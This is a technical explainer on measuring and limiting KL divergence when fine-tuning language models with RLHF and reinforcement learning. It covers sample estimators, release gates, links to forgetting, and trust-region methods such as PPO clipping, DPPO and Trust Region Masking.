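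Base-2 logarithms give KL divergence in bits, and one bit equals 0.693 nats. RLHF Book's *Q&A 2*, from an online course on RLHF, explains KL divergence as extra code length. In bits, candidate-first KL is the average number of extra bits needed to store the candidate's responses with a code designed for the reference.

Sampling temperature also affects the measured KL divergence. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares every token probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. A candidate's probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31, while a reference's probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 stay the same. The divergence rises from 0.020 to 0.076 nats with no change in the weights, so a gate should measure it at the temperature users will get.

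### The choice of prompts

KL divergence is never negative, so an average limit of $\delta$ allows the average divergence on a share $w$ of the test prompts to reach $\delta/w$. With a limit of 10 nats per response, 1 per cent of the prompts can have a divergence of 1,000 nats each if the rest have none. Sabbaghi and colleagues choose an average because fine-tuning is supposed to change the model's behaviour on the prompts it targets, but an average limit also allows unintended changes.

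Limiting the maximum KL divergence across prompts, rather than the average, would prevent small changes on most prompts from offsetting large changes on a few, but developers can only measure the maximum on the prompts they test. With few samples per prompt, the largest estimate may also be the noisiest. A more practical option is to set separate limits for groups of prompts, such as harmful requests, coding and each major language.

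### Estimating KL from samples

Nobody can sum over every possible response, so developers draw responses from the candidate and look up the probability that each policy gives them. For a response $y$, let

$$r = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{cand}}(y)}$$

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three estimators of candidate-first KL:

$$k_1 = -\ln r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln r)^2, \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \ln r$$

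$k_1$ follows directly from the definition of KL divergence. It is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is the true divergence, but individual samples can be negative. $k_2$ is never negative and closely approximates the divergence when the policies are similar, although it is biased in general. $k_3$ adds $r - 1$ to $k_1$ to reduce its noise. The added term averages to zero, because $\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{cand}}(y)\,r = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) = 1$, so $k_3$ is also unbiased. It is never negative, because $\ln r$ is at most $r - 1$.

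For a reference with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 and a candidate with 0.6 and 0.4, the estimators have these values:

| Sampled answer | Candidate's probability | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.182 | 0.0166 | 0.0157 |
| Second | 0.4 | −0.223 | 0.0249 | 0.0269 |
| Weighted average | | 0.0201 | 0.0199 | 0.0201 |

The average of $k_1$ over ten responses is negative if at least five are the second answer, which happens 37 per cent of the time. With 100 responses, the average is still negative 18 per cent of the time. A gate that used a negative estimate would pass the candidate under any positive limit. Reducing the standard error to 0.002 nats takes about 9,900 responses with $k_1$ and eight with $k_3$.

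Schulman found a similar advantage with normal distributions. At a true divergence of 0.005 nats, the standard deviation of $k_1$ was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for $k_2$ and $k_3$. At 0.5 nats the ratios were closer, at 2 for $k_1$ and 1.7 for $k_3$. However, $k_2$ was 25 per cent too high on average. He concluded that $k_3$ appears to be strictly better than $k_2$.

However, $k_3$ can fail badly when a candidate has almost stopped giving an answer that used to be common. Suppose the probability of a refusal falls from 0.5 to 0.01, a candidate-first divergence of 0.64 nats. When the candidate refuses, $r$ is 50 and $k_3$ is 45.1. Otherwise $k_3$ is 0.19. The standard deviation of $k_3$ is therefore about ten times that of $k_1$. A batch of 50 responses contains no refusals 61 per cent of the time, and the estimate is then 0.19, less than a third of the true value.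 A gate with a limit of 0.5 nats would therefore usually accept the candidate.

Developers can avoid much of this noise by using the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which the model computes anyway. At each position in a sampled response, they calculate the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions and add up the results. If the choice between refusing and complying depends on the first token, this method includes the 0.64 nats every time, whichever token the candidate samples. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) proves that an estimator of this type is unbiased and has no higher variance than the simple sampled estimate. In its experiments on fine-tuning for sentiment, variance fell substantially. The method needs the full distributions from both models, whereas $k_1$ and $k_3$ need only one probability per token from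 each.

All these estimators of candidate-first KL require responses from the candidate. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that on tokens from any other source, $k_3$ still gives non-negative results but no longer estimates either KL divergence. In the refusal example, the same formula averages 22.6 nats on the reference's responses, although the true divergences are 0.64 and 1.61. Differences between the software that generates the responses and the software that scores them can cause a smaller error of the same kind.

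### Estimators as training losses

An estimator that measures KL correctly can still be wrong as a training loss. The gradient of candidate-first KL with respect to the weights is

$$\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\,\nabla \ln \pi(y)\right]$$

Standard software differentiates the estimate on responses it has already sampled, and ignores the fact that new weights would produce different responses. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that this generally gives the wrong gradient, and they point to several open-source projects and papers with the mistake. For a response treated as a single action, the results are:

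| Estimator | Unbiased as a measurement? | Average gradient when used as a loss |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | Yes | Zero |
| $k_2$ | No | Candidate-first KL |
| $k_3$ | Yes | Reference-first KL |

The gradient of $k_1$ is $\nabla \ln \pi$, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so the penalty adds noise without pulling the policy back. The gradient of $k_2$ is the expression inside the expectation above. The gradient of $k_3$ is $(1-r)\nabla\ln\pi$, whose average is the gradient of the divergence with the two policies swapped. *KDRL* and *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) both report this contrast between $k_2$ and $k_3$. The latter also found that $k_3$ caused severe instability when training models that don't write strictly from left to right.

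In a response with many tokens, an early token affects which tokens the model can choose later, and therefore how far those choices diverge. Tang and Munos note that some implementations ignore this effect and compute only part of the gradient. Subtracting $k_1$ from the reward avoids the problem, because the reward then includes a penalty for the divergence of the whole response.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) tested $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss. The experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with verifiable answers, not human preferences, using penalty weights from 0.05 to 1. Putting $k_1$ in the loss made several runs unstable, and putting $k_3$ in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every weight. The refusal example suggests a reason for the collapse. With $k_3$ in the reward, the penalty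 is 45.1 for the rare refusals and 0.19 for all other responses, so it pushes the policy even further from the reference.

Training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward and with $k_3$ in the loss, the method GRPO made popular. At a penalty weight of 0.05, using $k_1$ in the reward instead of $k_3$ in the loss gave the Qwen model relative gains of 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on college science. For Llama, the gains were 16 per cent on mathematics and 4 per cent on science. A KL penalty in the training code does not replace measuring the finished candidate's KL divergence, because the penalty may control the divergence in the other direction or have no effect on average.

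### Targets and adaptive coefficients

Early RLHF systems aimed for a chosen KL divergence by adjusting the penalty coefficient $\beta$ during training. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* gives the rule that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues introduced in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019):

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

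If the measured divergence is 10 per cent above the target, $\beta$ rises by 1 per cent. If it is 20 per cent or more above, $\beta$ rises by 2 per cent, the most the rule allows. At that rate, doubling $\beta$ takes about 35 updates. An earlier version in PPO doubled or halved $\beta$ in a single update when the divergence was too far from the target.

This kind of controller makes runs easier to compare, because different random seeds end up with a similar divergence. It doesn't prevent the policy from exceeding the target during training, and it relies on the same noisy measurements as a gate does. For example, a negative $k_1$ estimate makes the controller weaken the penalty by the maximum amount. Developers still have to choose the target.

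### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

A KL limit is useful only if larger divergences tend to do more damage. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers, with GRPO using a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, instruction following and coding.

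At the same accuracy on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less and stayed closer to the original model. A quadratic function of KL divergence accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.71$). Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to noise in the KL and accuracy estimates. They measured the divergence on prompts from the new task, so developers can use the relationship without listing everything the model could do before.

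A more thorough test used a small network and hundreds of runs. The network first learned to classify clothing images and to identify digits as odd or even. The researchers then trained it only on digits and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Reference-first KL predicted this forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96 and candidate-first KL with 0.93, while no measure of weight changes exceeded 0.58. A gate would therefore have lost little predictive accuracy by using candidate-first KL in this setting.

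Another experiment changed the divergence directly. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many sets of labels were equally accurate. Supervised training on the accurate labels closest in KL to the network's original outputs caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This goes beyond the correlation across runs by suggesting that the distribution the model learns affects how much it forgets.

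In a comparison closer to preference training, Shenfeld and colleagues tested SimPO, a relative of DPO that learns from fixed pairs of good and bad responses. On the chemistry task, SimPO moved further from the original model than GRPO did for the same accuracy, and its pattern of forgetting resembled that of supervised fine-tuning. However, the pairs consisted of correct and incorrect answers, and no experiment used human preferences. They don't know why a larger divergence on a new task damages old abilities, or whether the relationship holds for the largest models. Their fitted curves don't identify a divergence at which the damage becomes unacceptable.

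### The drop at 0.3 per token

Sabbaghi and colleagues found that helpfulness dropped sharply at around 0.3 KL per token in all five models they tested. They trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and a Mistral model to respond safely, then fine-tuned each on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They varied the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of LoRA. Safety and helpfulness scores both declined as the divergence grew. In a second experiment with 48 combinations of settings for Mistral, most runs ended between 0.02 and 0.3 KL per token.

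A KL divergence of 0.3 is a poor choice for a safe limit because it marks a collapse, and safety had already declined at smaller divergences. The experiments also involved supervised fine-tuning after RLHF, and reward models provided the scores.

Their response was to train models that tolerate later changes better. Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO) maximises the lowest average reward that any policy within a given KL divergence could have. This is equivalent, for a suitable $\lambda$, to maximising

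$$-\lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\right]$$

together with the usual KL penalty, where $r(x,y)$ is again the reward. Suppose all of one policy's responses score 0.5, while another policy's responses score 0 or 1 equally often. Both average 0.5, but fine-tuning can lower the second average by making the zero-scoring responses more common. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the objective is 0.5 for the first policy and 0.14 for the second.

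The main test outside safety started from models with about 73 per cent accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark. After LoRA fine-tuning on 25,000 coding examples, accuracy fell to 42.3 per cent for the GRPO model and 64.5 per cent for the best FRPO model, although their coding scores were almost equal. In the safety experiments with Mistral, FRPO models also kept higher safety scores than GRPO models across the range of divergences. The damage at a given KL divergence depends on how developers trained the starting model, so a limit that suits one model may be too loose for another.

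Per-token and whole-response divergences are easy to mix up. To choose $\lambda$, Sabbaghi and colleagues derive $\lambda \approx \mathrm{std}(r)/\sqrt{2\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the largest allowed divergence of whole responses, but they then insert the per-token range of 0.02 to 0.3. This gives $\lambda$ between 0.09 and 0.35, a range that includes their experimental choice of 0.2. For 500-token responses, the corresponding whole-response range is 10 to 150 nats, which gives $\lambda$ between 0.004 and 0.016. Their experiments still favour 0.2, but they don't confirm the formula as derived.

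### Comparing limits

The next table converts several figures to nats, assuming a constant per-token average over a 500-token response. Sabbaghi and colleagues' penalty formula implies natural logarithms, so their values are taken as nats.

| Figure | Original value | Nats per token | Nats per 500-token response |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO's limit for one update, on simulated robots | 0.01 nats per action | 0.01 | 5 |
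| Low end of most fine-tuning runs, Sabbaghi and colleagues | 0.02 per token | 0.02 | 10 |
| Drop in helpfulness, Sabbaghi and colleagues | 0.3 per token | 0.3 | 150 |
| Gate for factual edits, Hoy and Celik | 0.7 bits per token | 0.49 | 243 |

At 0.3 nats, tokens sampled from the candidate are, by geometric mean, about 1.35 times as probable as under the reference. At 0.7 bits, the ratio is 1.62. The gate that Hoy and Celik tested therefore allows more change per token than the level at which helpfulness dropped in the other experiments. This doesn't show that their limit is too loose, because they measured short factual answers from a different model. They also used a token-averaged version of $k_1$, which is noisy in small samples. TRPO's figure applies only to a single update.

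Developers can set their own limit by fine-tuning the model with a range of settings, plotting the scores they care about against KL, and choosing a value below the KL at which any score first drops unacceptably. When they check updates against this limit, they need to measure KL with the same direction, prompts, temperature and estimator, and leave a margin for sampling error. They also need to recalibrate the limit if they change the starting model or training method.

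Even with a well-calibrated limit, you can't tell from the KL divergence which capability has changed. When Sabbaghi and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold while fine-tuning Mistral on general instructions, the divergence increased slightly and safety fell slightly, but helpfulness fell sharply. You also can't tell whether the change is an improvement or a regression, as the earlier example of two candidates at 0.020 nats showed.

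## KL limits inside a training step

A round of preference training consists of many training steps. In each step, the policy generates a batch of responses, and the optimiser uses them to update the weights one or more times. A gate at the end of the round detects excessive movement only after all these steps have run, so training algorithms also limit movement within each step. They leave out data that would push the policy too far, project the policy's output probabilities back inside a limit, or rescale the change to the weights.

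The limits apply to divergence from the sampling policy, which generated the batch. The policy in training differs from it after the first update on the batch. The two can also differ before that update if separate programs generate and score the responses, or if the responses come from weights several updates old. Most experiments with these methods use mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, not human preferences.

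### The flaw in PPO's clipping

For each sampled token, PPO computes the ratio $r$ of the current policy's probability to the sampling policy's. If the token's estimated advantage is $A$, it contributes

$$\min\big(rA,\; \mathrm{clip}(r, 0.8, 1.2)\,A\big)$$

to the objective. A token therefore stops pushing the weights once $r$ passes 1.2 if $A$ is positive, or falls below 0.8 if $A$ is negative.

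*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows with two examples that this rule works poorly with large vocabularies. If a rare token's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, the ratio is 100, so PPO blocks any further increase, although only about 0.001 of the total probability has moved. If a common token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.808, which is inside the interval, although 0.19 of the probability has moved. When all other tokens count as one outcome, the KL divergence of the sampling policy from the current one is 0.0009 nats for the rare token and 0.18 nats for the common one, so PPO allows a change about 190 times as large as the one it blocks.

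The total variation distance between the old and new next-token distributions is half the average of $|r-1|$ over tokens drawn from the old policy, where $r$ is a token's new probability divided by its old one. PPO tests $|r-1|$ only for the single token drawn, which is a very noisy estimate of that average. Most tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000 have tiny probabilities, so small absolute changes produce extreme ratios.

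Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems with GRPO to measure how much clipping hinders learning. Most of the tokens that clipping blocked had probabilities below 0.15. Removing clipping for tokens with probabilities below 0.1 made learning considerably faster. Removing only the upper limit for these tokens helped little. Removing only the lower limit sped up early learning, but the policy's output later became less varied and its reward fell. Removing both limits gave the best combination of speed and stability.

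Clipping also doesn't limit the update when $A$ is negative and $r$ is far above 1.2. PPO then applies the full gradient, multiplied by $r$, which is meant to pull a bad token's probability back down. But Li and colleagues point out that a large ratio can come from numerical differences between the programs that generate the responses and train on them. If such an error produces a ratio of 50, the update on that token becomes 50 times stronger.

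### Dropping tokens by estimated divergence

Qi and colleagues replace the ratio test with an estimate of the divergence between the two next-token distributions. Their method, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), drops a token from the update if the divergence exceeds $\delta$ and the update would push the token's probability further from its value under the sampling policy. It keeps every update that would bring the ratio back towards 1.

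Storing the full distributions from both policies at every position would take too much memory. DPPO therefore has a binary version that treats all tokens except the sampled one as a single outcome. The total variation distance is then the change in the sampled token's probability. The change is 0.00099 for the rare token in the earlier example and 0.19 for the common one, so a limit of 0.1 would allow the first and block the second. A more detailed version tracks the 20 most probable tokens separately.

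The binary and 20-token versions can both underestimate the true divergence. Suppose the sampled token's probability stays at 0.2 while a probability of 0.5 moves from one unsampled token to another. The binary estimate is zero, but the total variation distance is 0.5. In experiments with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, the two versions performed about equally well.

Qi and colleagues tested stability on 1,460 mathematics problems that the starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable algorithm should approach 100 per cent accuracy on them. DPPO did, but two methods with no trust region improved at first and then collapsed, despite a very low learning rate.

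The starting point for the limit turned out to be critical. Many open-source programs recompute the token probabilities with the training software and measure movement from those, rather than from the probabilities the generating software assigned. When Qi and colleagues made only this change to DPPO, training collapsed. Measuring from the recomputed policy ignores the gap between the generating and training software, so that gap can grow without triggering the limit.

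In another test, researchers looked for the smallest intervention that would prevent collapse. They started with an unstable method and blocked only updates that penalised a token whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. These were at most 0.5 per cent of updates, but blocking them stabilised training. A looser threshold of 0.8 did not stabilise it. Because the experiment left all other updates alone, it is good evidence that the blocked updates caused the collapse in this setting.

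In larger experiments on about 13,000 mathematics problems, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and scored higher on the AIME mathematics competition. The models included Qwen3-8B-Base and several versions of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

Two further experiments are closer to preference training because a learned reward model supplied the score. Qi and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-It on prompts from UltraFeedback and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on prompts from HH-RLHF, both preference datasets. DPPO reached a higher reward than GRPO in both experiments, but this could also reflect over-optimisation, since both methods optimise that reward. As a separate check, the researchers tested the Qwen model on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares responses with those of a baseline. The DPPO-trained model won 80.9 per cent of comparisons after a correction for length.

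### Dropping whole responses

Li and colleagues argue that dropping individual tokens cannot restore the improvement guarantee. The TRPO bound depends on the largest divergence in any context, and leaving a token out of the gradient doesn't change how far apart the two policies are. Their method, Trust Region Masking, drops the whole response if the KL divergence at any of its tokens exceeds $\delta$.

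The argument depends on how fast errors in the surrogate objective grow with response length. As in the example with the "Yes" and "No" openings, the error at each position is the product of how differently the policies choose the next token and how likely they are to have already reached different contexts. The three bounds differ in how they treat the second factor. In the formulas, $T$ is the number of tokens, $\kappa$ is the largest KL divergence at any token, and $K$ is the KL divergence of the whole response.

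| Treatment of earlier drift | Bound on the error | Growth with length | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the total variation distances of earlier tokens | $T(T-1)\kappa$ | $T^2$ | 1,677 |
| Add up their KL divergences, then apply Pinsker's inequality | $\tfrac{4}{3}T^{3/2}\kappa$ | $T^{1.5}$ | 35.0 |
| Apply Pinsker's inequality to the whole response | $2T\sqrt{\kappa K}$ | $T$ | 8.2 |

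The classical bound grows as $T^2$ because the estimated chance of reaching a different context rises in proportion to the number of earlier tokens. Pinsker's inequality takes a square root, so adding up KL divergences before applying it makes that estimate rise only with the square root of the number of tokens, which gives $T^{1.5}$. The linear bound uses one value of $K$ for every position and grows as $T$ only if $K$ stays constant as responses get longer. If $K$ increases in proportion to length, this bound also grows as $T^{1.5}$.

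The example has 4,096 tokens, $\kappa = 0.0001$ nats and $K = 0.01$ nats. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so even the smallest bound, 8.2, is too large to rule out any possible loss. To reduce the $T^{1.5}$ bound to 0.01, $\kappa$ would have to be about 0.00000003 nats. These numbers don't support Li and colleagues' description of their guarantee as the first non-vacuous one for long responses. In their ICML abstract, they make the more modest claim that the method "reduces the vacuity of traditional bounds".

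The guarantee also requires the KL limit to hold in every context the policy could reach, but Trust Region Masking checks only the responses in the batch. Li and colleagues suggest that an acceptance rate above 70 per cent gives reasonable confidence that the limit holds everywhere. But every rejected response contains a context where the limit is exceeded. Dropping the response prevents the optimiser from learning from it but doesn't bring the policies closer together.

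Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems, using different programs to generate responses and to train, and evaluated it on AIME 2025. Training collapsed with PPO's clipping but remained stable when they dropped responses whose largest token KL exceeded 0.05 nats or whose average exceeded 0.001. Looser limits of 0.1 and 0.002 each failed alone but worked together. The 0.05 limit is 500 times the value in the example. At that limit, with probabilities capped at 1, the $T^{1.5}$ bound for a 4,096-token response is about 2,600, so it can't explain why training was stable.

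A limit on the largest token KL also removes long responses more often than short ones. If each token has an independent 0.01 per cent chance of exceeding the limit, the method removes about 10 per cent of 1,000-token responses and 63 per cent of 10,000-token responses. The policy would then learn mostly from short responses. Li and colleagues propose a variant that adjusts for length.

### A limit on average drift

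*FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an average instead. It trains on one response per prompt, often generated by weights that are several updates old. It computes DPPO's binary KL divergence for every token, with the sampling policy as the first argument, and drops the response if the average over its tokens exceeds $\delta$. This requires only each sampled token's probability under the two policies, and averaging keeps the limit on the same scale for responses of any length.

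Hu and colleagues chose this test after a stricter one failed. In earlier runs, they accepted a response only if the geometric mean of its token ratios lay between 0.999 and 1.001. The rule rejected up to 99 per cent of the data, and training collapsed. So a tighter limit is not always safer. Rejecting 99 per cent of a batch of 128 responses leaves only one or two to determine the direction of the update.

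The replacement gate rejected far less, dropping 0.13 per cent of responses in one setting with $\delta = 0.003$ nats. The main comparison used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, trained on the same 1,460 problems that Qi and colleagues used, with responses about four updates old. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 rose from 21.7 to 33.7 per cent after about 5,900 updates with the gate, and to 30.6 per cent without it. The gated run was ahead at all seven evaluations after update 5,000. Accuracy typically changed by about 0.8 points between evaluations, so noise is unlikely to explain the 3.1-point difference.

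The benefit appeared only after thousands of updates and was less clear in a larger model. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to solve mathematics problems with a Python tool, with a gate in two configurations and without one in a third. After 1,000 updates, all three models still used the tool and had average accuracies between 64.0 and 66.5 per cent. A gate may matter more in longer runs, but this experiment doesn't show that one was necessary.

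The evidence appears to conflict on whether to drop individual tokens or whole responses. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a limit of 0.001 nats, applied either to each response's average or to each token. The run that dropped responses stayed stable for 2,160 steps and ended with 53.1 per cent on AMC23, a set of competition problems. The run that dropped tokens reached 51.9 per cent, then fell to 26.3 per cent by step 1,237. Hu and colleagues give the same explanation as Li and colleagues, that a dropped token still influenced the tokens after it. But DPPO also drops individual tokens, and it was stable in every experiment that Qi and colleagues reported.

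The difference may come from whether each rule considers the direction of the update. DPPO drops a token only if the update would increase the distance from the sampling policy. The token test in *FlashREINFORCE* drops every token over the limit, including those whose updates would have brought the policy back, so a token whose probability has drifted too far is not corrected. The studies also used different thresholds and loss functions, and neither tested DPPO's directional rule against a whole-response gate with everything else equal.

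### A gate without ratios

All these methods need the sampling policy's probabilities. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) questions that requirement. In GRPO, the ratio both reweights each gradient and determines which tokens are clipped. The team removed each function separately while training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. Removing the reweighting had little effect, but removing the clipping made training unstable. GRPO eventually collapsed when trained with only one update per batch, which keeps the ratio at 1 and so prevents any clipping.

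The alternative drops a response if the geometric mean of its token probabilities under the current policy is above about 0.86. It remained stable with one update per batch. In ordinary training on mathematics, it slightly outperformed GRPO on average, scoring 26.0 per cent against GRPO's 25.5 with the 3-billion-parameter model and 34.0 against 33.0 with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. It also took about 18 per cent less time than a version of GRPO that recomputes the old probabilities.

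This gate doesn't measure movement. Its theoretical justification is that changing a probability $p$ by a fixed amount $h$ produces a KL divergence of at least about $h^2/(2p(1-p))$, which is largest when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. However, the optimiser acts on logits, the scores that the network converts into probabilities. Changing one token's logit by a fixed amount $c$ produces a divergence of about $p(1-p)c^2/2$, which is smallest when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. The experiments therefore support the method better than the theorem does.

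### Projecting the distribution

Dropping tokens or responses loses any training signal they carry. A projection keeps them by replacing a next-token distribution that has moved too far with the closest one inside the KL limit. TROLL (Trust Region Optimization for Large Language Models) does this for each token in place of PPO's clipping.

Let $\mu$ be the sampling policy's next-token distribution and $q$ the distribution that the network currently proposes. The projection looks for the distribution $\pi$ that minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, q)$ subject to $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \mu) \le \delta$. If $q$ already satisfies the limit, the answer is $q$. Otherwise, adding the constraint to the objective with a multiplier $\eta$ and setting the derivative to zero gives

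$$\pi(a) \propto \mu(a)^{\eta/(1+\eta)}\, q(a)^{1/(1+\eta)}$$

The result is a weighted geometric average of the two distributions, and $\eta$ takes the value that makes the divergence exactly $\delta$.

Suppose the sampling policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the network proposes 0.9 and 0.1, and the limit is 0.02 nats. The proposal has a divergence of 0.37 nats. With $\eta \approx 4.4$, the projection gives about 0.6 and 0.4, which is at the limit. PPO would stop learning from a favoured token with a ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, but the projected distribution still depends on $q$, so a gradient can pass through it to the weights.

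The projection changes the output probabilities but not the weights, so if developers later run the network without it, the network will use its own probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Training therefore needs an extra term that pulls the network towards the projected probabilities, and developers still have to measure the KL divergence of the final weights.

QUATRO (Query-Adaptive Trust Region Policy Optimization) sets a limit for each prompt instead. If the limit applies to the new policy's divergence from the sampling policy $\mu$, the policy with the highest expected reward for prompt $x$ has the form

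$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \mu(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\lambda_x\big)$$

This is the solution of the RLHF objective, except that the coefficient $\lambda_x$ varies by prompt and the sampling policy replaces the fixed reference.

In the earlier example with a coefficient of 0.1, a reward difference of 0.04 between two answers led to a divergence of 0.02 nats, and a difference of 0.4 led to 0.60 nats. Suppose these differences come from two prompts in the same batch. Limiting each prompt to 0.02 nats sets their coefficients to about 0.1 and 1, and the policy moves to probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for the two answers to each prompt.

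Setting a KL limit for each prompt slows learning on prompts that need a large change. If the policy gives a dangerous answer to one prompt and a harmless but clumsy answer to another, the limit allows the same amount of change on both.

### Rescaling the step

A third approach keeps the direction of the whole update and changes only its length. *LoGRA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) combines this approach with compressed gradients, which reduce the memory needed for training.

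Let $D$ be the proposed change to all the weights and $\alpha$ the multiplier to apply to it. At $\alpha = 0$ the old and new policies are identical, so the KL divergence between them is zero. Zero is also its lowest possible value, so its slope there must be zero. The first term left in its expansion is therefore quadratic:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\theta} \,\|\, \pi_{\theta + \alpha D}) \approx \alpha^2 q$$

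Here $\theta$ stands for the current weights and $q$ is the predicted divergence of the full update. Setting $\alpha^2 q$ equal to $\delta$ gives the factor, which LoGRA caps at a chosen maximum:

$$\alpha = \min\left(\alpha_{\max},\, \sqrt{\delta/q}\right)$$

An update with four times the permitted divergence therefore shrinks to half its length. To predict $q$ before changing any weights, LoGRA calculates how fast each token's logit would change along $D$. At a sampling temperature of 1, $q$ is half the probability-weighted variance of these rates, averaged over a sample of positions.

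Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5 and the update would raise the first token's logit by 1. The rates are 1 and 0, their variance is 0.25, and $q$ is 0.125 nats. With a limit of 0.02 nats, $\alpha$ is $\sqrt{0.02/0.125} = 0.4$. Raising the logit by 0.4 gives probabilities of about 0.6 and 0.4 and an actual divergence of 0.0199 nats.

TRPO scales the natural-gradient direction by the same rule, and LoGRA extends that rule to any direction. But LoGRA's basic rule has no line search to check the actual divergence.

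To test the limit itself, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 7,500 mathematics problems, with two runs per setting. They averaged accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark over steps 700 to 800:

| KL limit per step (nats per token) | Accuracy | Average response length |
|---|---|---|
| None; fixed relative step size | 70.30% | 774 tokens |
| 0.0015 | 63.43% | 976 tokens |
| 0.00015 | 71.03% | 858 tokens |
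| Falling from 0.0002 to 0.00002 | 71.47% | 832 tokens |

The loosest limit did worse than no KL control, probably because LoGRA's rule also enlarges updates that fall below the limit, up to the maximum multiplier. This makes the limit a target for every step, so a high limit makes every step large. The differences among the other three settings are small given only two runs each. The run without KL control was also stable, so Zhang and colleagues don't claim that KL control is necessary for stability.

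The full method reduced average training memory for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by 45.7 per cent, with almost the same peak accuracy as ordinary training. The researchers also trained a 27-billion-parameter model for more than 1,100 steps, raising its score on held-out reasoning problems from 39.7 to 62.9 per cent. Neither result isolates the effect of the KL limit, because the first also involved a change in gradient compression and the second had no comparison run.

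The total movement over many steps also depends on their directions. Under the quadratic approximation, if each of 100 steps has a divergence of 0.00015 nats per token, the total is about 0.015 nats per token when the directions are unrelated and 1.5 when they are all the same.

### Interpolation and the KL penalty

Developers can also shorten a step without computing a KL divergence. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Slow-Fast Policy Optimization*, first take several gradient steps on one batch. They then move the weights part of the way back to where they started, and finish with one more gradient step from there. If $\theta_0$ is the starting point and $\theta_K$ the result after $K$ steps, the intermediate weights are

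$$\tilde{\theta} = \theta_0 + \alpha(\theta_K - \theta_0)$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The repeated steps average out some of the noise in a single gradient, and the interpolation limits the drift that comes from reusing old responses.

Wang and colleagues show that the interpolated point also maximises a linear estimate of the gain minus a penalty of $\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2/(2\alpha\eta)$, where $\eta$ is now the learning rate. This resembles a KL penalty but measures distance between weights, which predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence did in small-network experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues. Interpolation also pulls towards the start of the current step, whereas the usual KL penalty in GRPO pulls towards a fixed reference policy. Wang and colleagues add interpolation to GRPO without removing its KL term or clipping.

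The paper calls $\alpha$ an "implicit trust-region radius", but $\alpha$ doesn't set a maximum distance from the starting weights. If the repeated steps carry the weights twice as far, the interpolated point is also twice as far from the start. The final gradient step then adds movement that the interpolation doesn't control. If the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is, changes sharply, the method sets $\alpha$ to zero for the rest of training.

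Across six mathematics benchmarks, the method averaged 40.19 per cent accuracy with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, compared with 38.35 per cent for GRPO, and 50.53 per cent with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, compared with 47.73 per cent for GRPO. In the best case, it matched GRPO's highest accuracy with about a fifth of the generated responses. These gains reflect the combined effects of reusing each batch, interpolating and taking the final step.

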